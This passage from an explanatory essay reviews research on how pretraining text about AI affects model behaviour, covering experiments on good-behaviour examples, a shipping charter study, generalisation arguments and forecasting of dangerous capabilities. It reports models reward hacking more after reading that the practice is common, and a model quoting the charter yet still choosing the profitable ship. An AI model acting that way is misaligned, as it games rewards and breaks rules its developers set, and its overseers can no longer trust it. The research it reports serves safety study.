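| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The improvement extended to the textbook questions, so the model hadn't simply memorised the right choice for each situation. All four models then went through identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also chose it less often than the ordinary model, possibly because learning more about bad behaviour made that behaviour easier to train away.

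Developers may not need to repeat a whole pretraining run to get most of this benefit. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples near the end of pretraining lowered the finished model's rate of harmful choices to 15.2%. Adding about ten times as many tokens throughout pretraining lowered it only slightly further, to 13.2%. The good examples reduced average performance on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

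A choice between two written options is much simpler than a real decision, and Tice and colleagues say that their models are too weak for more realistic tests. But other evidence suggests that descriptions of AI can affect models' behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research on "reward hacking", in which a model earns a reward without doing the task properly. Models did this more often after reading documents that described it as common among language models, and less often after documents that described it as rare.

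The lasting effect that Tice and colleagues found seems to conflict with the shipping experiments, in which 164 examples overturned 190 million tokens of midtraining. The difference may be due to post-training. Tice and colleagues' safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and barely covered AI systems seeking power or deceiving their developers. Baines and colleagues included examples that directly contradicted the documents. Text about AI may set a model's behaviour in situations that post-training doesn't cover, but it is weak protection against post-training that rewards something else.

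Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. They fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven clauses, which the models learned perfectly with or without the midtraining. For the other two clauses, midtraining raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in their largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. These gains shrank when they replaced the midtraining documents that showed models following the two clauses with descriptions of the same behaviour. The smaller gains are a problem for developers who hope that a written set of principles will cover situations they can't demonstrate.

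Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In one model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the profitable ship. Baines and colleagues point out that AI companies may use better methods than the public ones.

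### Models that generalise properly

Branwen expects better generalisation to help with this problem. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that most improvements in ability do little for alignment because they are either narrow or too fragile to rely on in new situations. A chatbot that says acceptable things today might be following shortcuts that would fail if it were running a civilisation. But a model that had learned the general structure behind a large amount of moral writing, as some networks learn the rule behind division, would keep doing the right things for the right reasons.

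Branwen calls this a "genuinely moral AI" and considers it a good starting point, not a full solution. It should also be easier to inspect, because a network that had found a general method should contain something closer to a short procedure, which researchers could extract and check. Branwen also expects such models to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a model to make a mistake.

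The argument depends on moral writing having an underlying structure comparable to that of arithmetic. Moral writers disagree about the answers to many of their questions, whereas a division problem has one right answer. A model that generalised perfectly from their work might become very good at predicting each writer's opinion without adopting any of those opinions.

Better generalisation also can't settle a question that the training data leaves open. In the ambiguous shipping examples, following the charter and maximising profit both fit every choice. Even a model that fully understood both rules would need a reason to prefer one. Developers could supply that reason by adding examples where the rules lead to different choices, but they would first have to notice the ambiguity. Better generalisation would help more after that, when the model has to apply the chosen rule to new cases. This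 benefit is untested because nobody has trained a catapulted language model.

### How much warning people would get

The order in which models learn also affects how much time people have to prepare. In the late surge that the 2021 researchers feared, safety tests on one generation of models would be of little use in predicting how the next would behave. Three successive models might score 5%, 6% and 7% on a test of a dangerous ability, and the fourth might score 80%.

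The record so far shows no such surge in general ability, which makes forecasts from earlier models more useful. Narrow skills can be harder to forecast. Gu and colleagues found that a model's ability to calculate slopes could appear abruptly, and a dangerous skill that is rare in the corpus might also appear this way. Testers who tracked only average scores could miss it.

Even steady progress can leave little time, depending on how often a system must succeed to do harm. Imagine a dangerous project that would take a skilled person 64 hours, and a system that completes 16-hour tasks half the time. If that 16-hour horizon doubles every seven months, the system will succeed at the project half the time in 14 months. But an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only a 10% chance per attempt. If fatal errors occur at a constant rate, the length of task that a system completes 10% of the time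 is

$$t_{10} = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 2}\, t_{50} \approx 3.3\, t_{50}$$

The system already has a 10% chance on tasks of about 53 hours. It would reach 64 hours in about two months, not 14.

Tests can also underestimate a model because it is imitating a less capable writer or has learned to refuse. The brief training that nost recommended before a test avoids much of this problem, and O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks work in a similar way. If a model recovers dangerous knowledge after a few hundred steps, it probably already had most of that knowledge. If it still fails after 10,000 steps, ignorance is a much better explanation than imitation or refusal.

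If memorising holds back reasoning, as Branwen and Karpathy suspect, models would remain unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Dangers that depend on long, original plans would then come later, which may give people more time to address them. The delay wouldn't apply to dangers that depend on stored facts, because a model can give someone hazardous information without reasoning well.

The extra time could also end abruptly if someone found a way round the limit. A catapulted model might do worse than ordinary ones at first and look like a failed experiment. Safety testers who relied on standard benchmarks could therefore dismiss it shortly before it became much more capable, so they would need to test it on the hard problems that Branwen proposes.

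The 2021 researchers worried that a training objective that gave more weight to logical consistency would bring highly intelligent models sooner. They thought it might also produce clearer internal concepts, which would help with alignment, but not enough to make up for the lost time.

They estimated how large the effect might be from the way people chose GPT-3's best samples. Picking the best of $n$ samples applies about $\log_2 n$ bits of selection, so picking the best of 16 applies 4 bits, or 0.008 bits per token in a 500-token passage. Since even light selection made GPT-3 seem much more coherent, they suspected that a small improvement in the right part of the loss could do the same. But that part is difficult to find, because a model can also lower its loss by 4 bits by memorising a town's name.

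Later attempts to reward reasoning during pretraining have brought useful gains, but not the sudden leap the researchers feared. Some changes to pretraining also avoid this trade-off. Filtering out weapons-related biology and adding stories about well-behaved AI both changed what models learned without making them better at reasoning.
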